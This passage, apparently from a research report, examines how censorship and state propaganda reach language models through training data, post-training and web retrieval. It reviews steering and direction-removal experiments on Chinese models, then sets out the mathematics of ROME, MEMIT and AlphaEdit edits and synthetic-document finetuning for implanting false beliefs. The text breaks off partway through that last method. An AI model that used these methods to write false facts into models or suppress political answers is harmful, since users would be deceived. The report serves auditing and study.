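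Using a model as the judge let the team test more questions and more chatbots. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. A correction based on human ratings hardly changed the results. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear difference of this kind for the United States or Britain.

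The pattern held for questions from real people, 822 from ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the team's sample of Chinese speakers' political requests to ChatGPT, half were for help with writing something, such as a school essay. An official framing could therefore reach people who never used a chatbot, through the texts it helped write.

These audits show that the language of a question changes the answer, because the researchers asked the same questions in different languages. The link to state media is an inference. People who write in Chinese may view their government more favourably for other reasons, and a developer could have post-trained a model differently in each language.

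The last study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language, such as Vietnam, Hungary and Sweden. Across 4,941 questions, when a country had little press freedom, four models tended to describe its government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the language made little difference or the local answers were slightly more critical. The pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models were not simply more positive in languages such as Turkmen.

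This is a correlation among 37 countries, and the ones without a free press differ from the others in many ways. People there may praise the government out of fear or conviction, even where state media have little influence on them. Some of the languages also have little text online. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all. The case is strong for China, where they also have the training text and an experiment, but for the other countries it rests almost entirely on the correlation.

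Because the models in the paper are now old, Solomon Messing, one of its authors, reran the main audits on current models for Waight and colleagues' companion website. Every current model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was -0.89, where -1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

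The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases. Some of that increase could be due to a change in the test, since the newer models received different instructions and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, according to the site's *Memorization Evidence* page. The language comparison improved on the original by using a panel of six judge models, but it left out refusals. The site's *Model Audit* page reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the questions in at least one language and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%, so the results for those two models cover only the questions they answered.

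### Text that a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a government can also feed them false stories without going through their training data. A chatbot can find a story the day after it is published. Some propagandists seem to be trying this. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, believes the network's main audience is chatbots rather than people.

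Web search did not at first make chatbots more reliable on such stories. In September 2025, NewsGuard found that they answered all of its test questions, having previously declined some, and had become more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that some confused established newspapers with Russian imitations.

A later test had more encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. They also collected ordinary search results and the AI summaries that appear above them.

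The chatbots rejected the false story about three-quarters of the time. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots corrected the false premise. The other quarter included muddled answers and complete failures. Meta AI treated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

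AI summaries did worse than the chatbots. Google's rejected most of the false stories, Bing's failed to reject most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. NPR also found that the chatbots left false stories entirely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the summaries did so more often. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Google objected that the questions were rare and that some of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

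The stories were so recent that the chatbots must have relied mainly on what they found online. The test was relatively easy because NewsGuard had already fact-checked every story, the questions were in English, and a rebuttal was probably available for most of the stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Contested facts usually have this mix of sources in a country that censors opposing accounts. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would answer a question in Chinese about an event that Chinese websites may not mention.

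An auditor can often distinguish this route from the others by turning off web search. If the false claim disappears, it came from the pages the chatbot retrieved. If it remains, it probably came from the model or its instructions.

### Inherited or trained in

A model can pick up an official account from its training data without anyone having tampered with it. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese, and there is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained them to do so. An auditor who tested a suspect model only in Chinese could easily mistake this inherited slant for a deliberate change. To reduce this risk, the auditor can ask a model from another country the same questions in the same language, and treat only the differences between the two models' answers as suspicious.

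Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their questions, in English as well as Chinese. In Messing's rerun, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable of nine current models in both languages. The gap in refusals that Pan and Xu measured also persists in English. Chinese and American models are trained on much the same English text, so these differences in English point to deliberate post-training. However, Chinese developers may use a larger share of Chinese text, and the Llama experiment showed that Chinese text can influence English answers too.

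*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) observes that post-training takes far less computing power than pretraining and gives the developer direct control. The developer chooses the example answers and the people who rate them. If it trains the model to follow written guidelines, it can change the political line by editing a document. These are good reasons for a government to use post-training if it can give orders to the developer. A government that wants to influence a foreign company's model has no such control, but if it already runs a large state media system, influencing the model through training data costs it nothing extra.

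The two sides of this debate partly measure different things. Pan and Xu's clearest results are about refusals, while Waight and colleagues measured how favourable the answers were and left refusals out. Ordinary web pages contain plenty of praise for the Chinese government but few refusals to discuss it. A Chinese model could well have learned its tone from web pages in pretraining and its refusals in post-training, so an auditor should look for the cause of each separately. False statements are harder to trace because either stage could produce them.

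A difference between a model's answers in two languages is weak evidence for either slanted training data or deliberate training by the developer. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a Chinese model, answered 32 sensitive questions accurately and in detail in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, yet refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. The model had evidently learned the facts, and its developer probably trained it to refuse mainly in Chinese. An auditor who blamed every difference between languages on slanted training data would have missed this.

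A better test compares the finished model with its base model, the version after pretraining and before post-training. If the base model continues a text about 4 June with the official account, the slant came from the pretraining text. If the official account appears only in the finished model, post-training introduced it or at least brought it out. The auditor should test the base model many times with different openings, because base models give inconsistent answers when asked for a view. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers to an American political survey, while their post-trained versions were as consistent as strong partisans.

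On that evidence, partisanship comes mainly from post-training. But *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compared the base and finished versions of Llama 3.1, concluded that post-training had changed the model only superficially and left a partisan structure inside it intact. The results are compatible if the earlier evidence describes what a model says and *The Neutral Mask* describes what it has learned. Both results are about American opinions and might not apply to contested facts.

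In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for subjects on which the two still differed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two models differed more on politically sensitive questions about China than on ordinary prompts, by 4.3 or 5.0 standard deviations depending on the measure. The base and finished versions of Llama 2 showed no such difference, which suggests that something in Qwen's post-training was responsible. The result for DeepSeek-7B was much weaker, at 0.9 or 1.8 standard deviations.

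Haselhorst and colleagues stress that their method can't show intent. Post-training changes a model in many ways, and some changes on sensitive subjects could be side effects of general caution. An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a government rule's part in a slant that comes from the training text. China's technical standard makes developers reject sources with too much forbidden material, so regulation may shape a Chinese base model before post-training begins. To rule this out, an auditor would need the list of sources the developer rejected, or would have to train a second model with those sources put back.

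## What studies of censored models' internals show

Post-training could make a model give an official account either by overwriting what the model had learned about an event or by leaving that knowledge in place and changing what the model does with it. If the knowledge is still there, an auditor may be able to bring it out and compare it with the model's usual answer. Researchers have looked for such knowledge by reading and then altering the activations of open-weight models.

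Frank ran the widest of these studies, published in March 2026, on eight Chinese models and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, all with fewer than ten billion weights. He describes their behaviour in three stages: a model detects a sensitive topic, routes it to a policy, such as refusing or giving the official account, and generates an answer that fits the policy. Nobody has observed these stages as separate parts of a model. Frank infers the routing stage from cases where altering a model's activations changes its answers even though it can still recognise the topic. He accepts that a differently organised model could produce the same results.

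### Why recognising a topic proves little

To test detection, Frank used a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify a property from a model's activations. He wrote 24 prompts on subjects sensitive in China and 24 matched prompts on other subjects, and recorded the activations at the end of each prompt. The probe learned to separate the two groups perfectly at every layer he tried in all nine models.

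Frank also got scores of 100% from a probe trained on questions about food and technology and from one trained on randomly shuffled labels, which contained no pattern to learn. The perfect score on Chinese politics therefore doesn't show that the model has a built-in mechanism for detecting the topic.

A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, as long as the points are not all on one line. In the same way, a flat boundary can divide 48 points into any two groups once the space has 47 dimensions. Qwen3-8B turns each prompt into a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so a probe can always separate its own training prompts perfectly, even if the groups are meaningless.

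A better test is whether a probe works on a topic that was not in its training prompts. Frank trained probes on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested them on a sixth. Across eight models, they scored between 93.8% and 100%, while probes with shuffled labels scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Those scores come from each model's best layer. When Frank averaged over the middle and later layers instead, the score for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, dropped from 94.8% to 78.8%.

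The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity as a general property, but this does not show that they are censored. The probe scored 99% on Phi-4-mini, an American model. Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model that Frank examined separately, also recognised the sensitive topics, yet it refused none of the English prompts and only 6.2% of the Chinese ones. An auditor could use a successful probe to show that a model can recognise what a question is about, but not to predict how it will answer.

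### The same topics, different answers

For Frank, two people coded 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. An answer could fall into more than one category, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Accurate | Official framing | Evasive | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
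| GLM-4-9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

All four models recognised the topics about equally well, so recognition cannot explain the differences in their accuracy. Chinese law alone cannot explain them either, since GLM-4 comes from a Chinese company and was by far the most accurate of the four.

The last column is weak evidence of deliberate falsification. Phi-4-mini, which was not trained by a Chinese company, gave wrong facts in 19% of its answers, almost as many as Qwen2.5-7B. Small models often get history wrong, so these may be ordinary mistakes. DeepSeek's rate is higher than Phi-4-mini's, but only by about five answers out of 32.

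### What happened when Frank removed the direction

Frank next tried to switch off the censorship. In four models (GLM-4-9B, the small DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B), he computed a direction from the sensitive and matched prompts and removed it while each model ran.

In the first three models, no answer confused the event in question with a different one. In a pooled sample of 32 answers, the number that human readers judged accurate rose from 15 to 17 after the direction was removed, partly factual answers rose from five to seven, and evasive ones fell from six to four. There was little refusal to remove, because these three models had refused only 4% to 10% of the prompts to begin with. The experiment shows that removing the direction did little damage, but gives little evidence that it released much suppressed knowledge. Frank's conclusion that removing the direction takes away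 the censorship and lets the model answer correctly is therefore stronger than the results support.

Qwen3-8B behaved very differently. It stopped refusing but began to confabulate, or confidently make things up. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period of permitted criticism in China in the 1950s. Frank puts the confabulation rate at 72%. Of 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the right event the wrong date, and 14% were generic text that was off topic. Another 19% were garbled, and only 1% were accurate.

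He believes that in this model knowledge of a topic and the cue to censor it share a direction, so removing one damages the other. That may be true of the direction he removed, but he computed it by comparing prompts on different subjects, so it captured whatever distinguishes a question about Tiananmen from a question about something else. Removing that information would be expected to make the model lose track of the subject. When Jiralerspong and Bricken shifted Qwen3-8B along a different direction, it gave a largely accurate account of 4 June, so the facts and the censorship must be at least partly separable in this model.

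Frank's settings also reversed the direction instead of just removing it, so the invented answers may come partly from activations that the model never has in normal use. When he repeated the experiment with new prompts, the model refused almost none of them even at his weakest setting, but the unaltered model had not refused any of them either.

An auditor could not reuse one direction for every topic and model. The direction Frank computed from Tiananmen prompts ended Qwen3-8B's refusals on that topic, but one he computed from eight topics together reduced the model's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. When he applied Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4, refusals fell from five of 48 prompts to four, which could easily be chance.

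In an April follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the parts of the model that turn recognition into refusal. He examined attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and narrowed Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads down to ten. He then ran the model on a sensitive prompt but replaced one head's activations with those from a matched harmless prompt, and did the reverse. He measured how much each swap changed the probability that the model assigned to an ordinary answer.

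One head in layer 17 stood out as a possible trigger. It focused on the sensitive word in a question, and disabling it weakened the contributions of five of the six later heads Frank tested. But its own effect was tiny, with the swaps moving his measure by 1.13% of the gap between sensitive and harmless prompts in one direction and 0.34% in the other. He did not test whether disabling this head changes Qwen3-8B's written answers.

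He did run such a test on Phi-4-mini, using harmful requests instead of political questions. With the equivalent head disabled, the model still refused 32 of 33 requests. When he intervened on ten heads across several layers, it refused only eight. If political refusals work the same way, an auditor should not expect to find one head that controls them. The head in Qwen3-8B would also have been easy to overlook, because it ranked 292nd by direct contribution to the output.

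### Refusals and missing reasoning

Cyberey and Evans computed their directions from a model's behavior rather than the question's subject. They took 1,000 harmful and harmless instructions, estimated how likely a model was to refuse each one, and gave more weight to the instructions with the clearest response. In most of the eight models they tested, pushing against the resulting direction brought the probability of refusing a harmful request below 10%. Pushing the other way made models refuse harmless requests, and Qwen2.5-7B's probability of refusing them rose from 1% to 100%.

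This part of their study did not involve politics. To test political subjects, Cyberey and Evans used three models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The three are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned to reason from examples written by DeepSeek-R1. Cyberey and Evans gave them 1,455 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China, and recorded how often a model used a refusal phrase and how often it skipped its reasoning. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

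| Model size (weights) | Refusal phrase | Skipped reasoning | Skipped reasoning without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 33% |

On other prompts, the models skipped their reasoning for at most 3% of harmless requests and about 5% of harmful ones, so the behavior is fairly specific to Chinese politics. A count of refusal phrases would miss the answers in the last column. Cyberey and Evans found that these answers often supported the government's position, although they give examples instead of a count.

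Naseh and colleagues had found the same empty reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 itself. The original Qwen2.5 models do not write out their reasoning this way, so the distilled versions probably learned it from R1's examples. If so, a developer who trains a model on the output of another company's model can reproduce that company's restrictions without intending to censor anything.

Cyberey and Evans could also measure the missing reasoning precisely. Immediately after the marker that opens the reasoning, the model produces a blank line if it skips the reasoning and a single line break if it begins to reason. They subtracted the probability of the line break from the probability of the blank line to get a score between -1 and 1, which they used to compute a direction for suppressed reasoning. This direction tracked the score more closely than their first direction tracked refusals, because the score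 did not depend on searching answers for phrases.

When researchers steered the 7-billion-parameter model against this direction, it began to reason again and listed reasons why Tiananmen is taboo in China, including political suppression and government censorship. The model must have learned this before the experiment, since steering adds no information about history.

When asked about Taiwan without steering, the model skipped its reasoning and repeated the Chinese government's position that there is only one China. At a steering strength of -0.5 it described the issue as complicated, and at -1.5 it called Taiwan an independent nation. Part of the question concerns values, and the answer changed with the steering strength, so there is no reason to treat any one setting as the model's true view. Steering can reveal what a model is able to write, but an auditor still needs outside evidence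 to decide which version is correct.

### Removing refusals from a larger model, and adding them

In December 2025, García-Ferrero and colleagues applied similar methods to Qwen3-Next-80B, a much larger model. Searching for stock phrases did not work for detecting refusals in the models they tested, so they used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to judge responses by their broad definition of refusal, which includes deflections and state-aligned answers.

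Their main improvement was a better way to compute the direction:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (m₁ - m₀)

m₁ is the average activation for prompts the model refuses, and m₀ is the average for prompts it answers. Σ measures how much the activations vary among the answered prompts, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and m₁ exceeds m₀ by 2 on both. Among answered prompts, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Simple subtraction gives the direction (2, 2), while the new method gives roughly (0.5, 2). The new direction gives less weight to the number that varies more among answered prompts, so steering with it disturbs ordinary answers less.

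The table shows the share of prompts that the models refused, using the judge's broad definition of refusal. The full method also weighted each prompt by how clearly the model refused or answered it.

| Model | 340 prompts on Chinese politics | 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, unaltered | 92% | 99% |
| 80B, simple subtraction | 33% | 81% |
| 80B, full method | 24% | 99% |
| 4B reasoning model, unaltered | 81% | 98% |
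| 4B reasoning model, full method | 35% | 78% |
| 4B standard model, unaltered | 89% | 99% |
| 4B standard model, full method | 33% | 55% |

In the large model, the full method removed most of the political refusals without changing the refusals of harmful requests. It also lowered the model's score on a set of engineering questions from 77% to 68%. The comparison with simple subtraction is not quite fair, because the full method also learned from a larger and more varied set of prompts. When simple subtraction used that larger set, it worked less well on the political prompts, and the model still refused 59% of them.

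The small models also stopped refusing many harmful requests. García-Ferrero and colleagues suspect that a small model represents all kinds of refusal in much the same way. Frank's measurements complicate this explanation. In four of the five models where he compared them, the direction for sensitive politics was almost at right angles to the direction for harmful requests, and these were all small models. Yet removing the direction for harmful requests from Qwen3-8B still changed its political answers, so two behaviours can apparently remain connected even when their directions are separate.

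García-Ferrero and colleagues then reversed the steering on the large model to increase refusals, and asked it about politics around the world, such as whether Britain's health service is collapsing. Steering raised the refusal rate on these questions from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general requests, and to 72% with a modest effect. An operator could therefore use this method to make a model avoid many political questions, but when the researchers aimed for 100%, the model also refused most general requests and became almost useless.

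They also suggest that carefully chosen prompts could produce a direction for deflecting questions or omitting information instead of refusing. These behaviors would be closer to official framing and harder for users to notice. Their experiment measured only the overall refusal rate, so the suggestion remains untested.

An auditor would struggle to spot such a direction by looking for a few unusual numbers. At the layer where the direction tracked refusals best, its ten largest entries made up only 1.9% of its total size.

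García-Ferrero and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were true, which is a large gap in the study. They describe many of the answers as balanced, but a fluent answer can be wrong. Frank's altered Qwen3-8B, for example, did not refuse, but it described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. A lower refusal rate shows that a model answers more often, and auditors still have to check whether those answers are accurate.

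### From refusal to official framing

Frank's most cited comparison covers three generations of Qwen. He gave each model 16 accusatory or provocative prompts in Chinese, two on each of eight topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers that were not refusals from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure government talking points that deny established facts).

| Model | Released | Refused | Official-framing score |
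|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2% (1 of 16) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% (4 of 16) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0% (0 of 16) | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% (0 of 16) | 5.00 |

The newest models refused nothing and got the maximum score for official framing, so counting only refusals would mislead an auditor here too. All the models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, so they don't favour governments in general.

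The table is less convincing as evidence of a trend, because refusals rose before they fell and official framing was already strong in 2024. Each refusal changes a model's refusal rate by 6.25 percentage points. If Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were equally likely to refuse, all four refusals would still come from Qwen3-8B about one time in 20. The zero for Qwen3.5-9B also depends on how refusal is defined, since two of its answers were short scripted replies that Gemini classified as similar to refusals.

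Small samples also distorted Frank's comparison of Chinese and Western topics, which covered 46 models. He first used eight prompts of each kind, so a single answer shifted the result by 12.5 percentage points. When he increased this to 32, the apparent bias faded in other models besides Kimi-K2. The gap fell from 75 points to -3 for a version of DeepSeek-V3 and from 61 to zero for MiniMax, another Chinese model. For Baidu's Ernie, it rose from -50 to 74.

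Of the 38 models that gave usable results in the larger test, 29 had gaps of no more than 10 points. Only four had gaps above 20 points: Ernie and Qwen3-8B at 74, a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21, and Amazon's Nova. The results depend on the choice of prompts as well as their number. Qwen3-8B refused 25% of the 16 Chinese prompts, but only nine of 120 prompts in Frank's April study, eight of them about Tiananmen.

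Relying on one AI judge is another weakness. Frank had people and models classify the same 96 answers from his removal experiments. Gemini labelled 43 as evasive in the Communist Party's favour, but the human reader agreed on only 14. The reader considered about half of the other 29 partly factual and a fifth accurate. Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model, also labelled twice as many answers evasive as the human reader. Some other models refused to classify such answers, and whether a model refused could change between versions.

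Gemini also produced the official-framing scores, so they may be too high. In the earlier table, human readers found official framing most often in Qwen2.5-7B, followed by DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-mini and GLM-4. Gemini's scores put the four models in the same order, so the ranking is probably sound, but nobody has checked the perfect scores for Qwen3.5 against human judgement.

Other researchers have found the same kind of control in different models. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics and got an error or an empty reply for only 12. The content of its answers was still substantially censored, especially on topics that might encourage collective action. Yang and colleagues describe a move from refusal to reframing in Chinese models that accept images. There is good evidence that a model can refuse very little and still give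 the official account, but it is less certain that Chinese companies in general are replacing refusals with official framing.

China's technical standard limits refusals, which gives them a reason to do so. But this rule does not explain the whole sequence. The standard's predecessor already tested for refusals and is older than all four Qwen models in the table, yet Qwen3-8B refused more often than Qwen2.5-7B.

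### Whether the facts are still in the model

The steered answers about Tiananmen, GLM-Z1's accurate answers in English and the Qwen3 models' occasional correct answers about the Uyghurs are among the results suggesting that knowledge survived post-training. García-Ferrero and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the training text is so large that a developer would struggle to remove every trace of a topic or viewpoint.

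This evidence is strongest for famous events such as Tiananmen, which are covered in a great deal of text in many languages. A model may have no knowledge of a little-known arrest that only a few Chinese websites reported, in which case steering could not recover it. There is also less evidence for the newest models. Frank's probes show that Qwen3.5 recognises sensitive topics, but he did not try the removal experiment on it. Recognising that a question is about Tiananmen takes much less knowledge than accurately describing what happened there.

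A knowledge edit is a small, targeted change to a model's weights meant to replace one fact with another. None of these studies found that a company or government had released a model with such an edit, and no case is known from other published work. Ordinary post-training can explain these results, since the restrictions covered whole topics and the models often retained the correct information. However, the researchers were not looking for edits. They chose subjects already known to be sensitive and mostly measured refusals or tone, so they could easily have missed an edit that changed a single date or name.

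## How a false fact is written into a model

An edit that changes a single name or date starts by dividing the fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "the Space Needle is in Seattle", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is its location, and the object is Seattle. The editor keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object with another, such as Paris. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is tiny by today's standards, but later methods build on the same arithmetic.

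### Facts as a lookup

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time. The block multiplies the token's activations by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a lookup table. Its input, a list of numbers, is the key, k, and its output is the value, v = W k. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value adds information about it, such as its city, to the activations. Attention heads in later layers carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

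The evidence for this comes from 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete. On average, the model gave the right word a probability of 27%. When the researchers added random noise to the subject's name, the probability fell to about 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored the original activations at a single token and layer. Restoring them at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered nearly half of the lost probability, and further tests pointed to the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers.

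Some facts don't fit the pattern. For example, to recall where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the model relied on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". ROME makes its change at the last token of the name, so for such a subject it may make the change in the wrong place.

### Deriving the ROME edit

ROME computes a key for the subject, k*, and a new value for it to return, v*. It finds the key by running the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the keys at the last token. It finds the value by searching for an output of the feed-forward block that makes the model most likely to answer "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower. No weights change during either step.

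The last step stores the new pair in W while disturbing the existing contents as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the keys that W already stores, and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, the matrix with the smallest total squared error between W K and V. Setting the derivative of that error to zero gives

W C = V Kᵀ, with C = K Kᵀ

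Here ᵀ turns columns into rows, and C records how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Nobody can list every key in a trained model, so the researchers estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

The edited matrix W' should also have the smallest possible error on the old pairs, but it must satisfy W' k* = v* exactly. The standard method for such a constraint, Lagrange multipliers, adds one term with an unknown vector Λ:

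W' C = V Kᵀ + Λ (k*)ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (W' - W) C = Λ (k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C, written C⁻¹, gives W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ. Inserting this into the constraint W' k* = v* determines Λ, and the complete edit is

W' = W + (v* - W k*) (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

The first bracket is the correction, which is the value W should return for the subject minus the value it returns now. The row (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ determines how much of the correction each key receives. The denominator is a single number that makes k* receive exactly the full correction. A column multiplied by a row is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

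The smallest useful example has two dimensions. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, [[1, 0], [0, 1]], which returns every key unchanged. Let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1).

- The current value is W k* = (1, 0), so the correction is (0, 1) - (1, 0) = (-1, 1).
- The row is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, so the edit adds [[-1, 0], [1, 0]] to W.
- The result is W' = [[0, 0], [1, 1]].

The edited matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), so a key at right angles to the edited one is unaffected. But it now sends the key (0.8, 0.6), which W left unchanged, to (0, 1.4).

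### Why an edit spills over

The key (0.8, 0.6) changed because it overlaps with (1, 0). Their dot product is 0.8, so it received 80% of the correction, or (-0.8, 0.8). If (1, 0) stood for the Space Needle, (0.8, 0.6) might stand for another Seattle landmark, and the edit would also shift that landmark's location towards Paris. The researchers looked for this effect, called spillover, after changing Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. Several rival methods also changed the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, but ROME did not.

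Real edits have two advantages over the example. Their keys have thousands of entries, so the keys for different subjects can differ more. With a realistic C, multiplying by C⁻¹ also shrinks the edit in directions common among existing keys.

Other facts about the same subject are harder to protect. When a sentence names the Space Needle first, the model looks up the key before it has processed the words that show whether the sentence is about the tower's city, height or architect. All three facts depend on the same key, so the new value has to change the city without changing the height or architect. The penalty on "Space Needle is a" protects only the general idea of what the Space Needle is.

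An edit also works in only one direction. GPT-2 XL stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. Someone falsifying the date of an event would also need two edits, since a question could start from the event or from the date.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts at once by spreading them over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8.

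For each fact, MEMIT finds a change to the activations at layer 8 that makes the model give the new object. It then edits layers 3 to 8 in order. The edit to layer 3 aims to produce one sixth of that change, the edit to layer 4 aims to produce one fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8, which aims to produce the rest. If every edit meets its target exactly, each layer contributes a sixth. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each edit because changing one layer changes the input to later layers.

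Within a layer, MEMIT weighs the new facts against the old ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this as the main difference from ROME, which requires the new fact to fit exactly. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the new facts and the columns of R their corrections. C₀ is an estimate of C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old knowledge counts. The change to W is

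Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁ K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

If C₀ is the identity, this formula makes only half of the correction in the earlier example, so the key (1, 0) returns (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A smaller C₀ would complete more of the edit but also change the outputs for related keys more.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, protect old knowledge by restricting the direction of the change. They collect the keys to preserve in a matrix K₀, typically using 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and look for directions that these keys barely use. A matrix P removes everything outside those directions from the edit. Then Δ P K₀ = 0, and

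(W + Δ P) K₀ = W K₀

so the preserved keys return the same values as before, however large the edit is.

Suppose the edit in the example has to preserve the key (0.8, 0.6), which the ROME edit changed. It can then act only along the perpendicular direction, (0.6, -0.8). Without the terms that limit the size of the change, the result is W' = [[0, 4/3], [1, -1/3]]. This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, but it sends (0, 1), which the ROME edit did not change, to (4/3, -1/3). AlphaEdit protects the knowledge in its sample but can disturb knowledge outside it.

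This problem is smaller in a real layer than in two dimensions, because a real layer has many more directions to choose from. But real keys use almost every direction a little, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its measured use falls below a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, found that the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits and worked less well on some newer models. The published code is written for a particular arrangement of the weights, but some models use a different one. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, merges matrices that other models keep separate.

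All three methods need facts that fit the pattern of subject, relation and object. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to use AlphaEdit for longer stories by splitting each one into single-sentence edits. One sentence gave the margin of a 2022 vote on abortion in Kansas. The model could not connect it with the rest of the story unless it included the year and the state. But with those details added, the activations at the last token of the subject represented a long phrase instead of one clear subject, and the edit attached the new value to that phrase. An official account of a massacre would raise the same difficulty, because it has to explain what the soldiers were doing, who died and why people protested.

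### Training on documents from an invented world

Synthetic document finetuning handles longer stories by letting training determine how the model stores them. Slocum and colleagues begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, the description would have to specify whether the length of a year changes. One of their simpler false claims is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

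A second language model then turns the description into documents. It lists types of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and proposes specific ideas for each type. It writes a document for each idea, then criticises and revises the draft. The main experiments used 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total.

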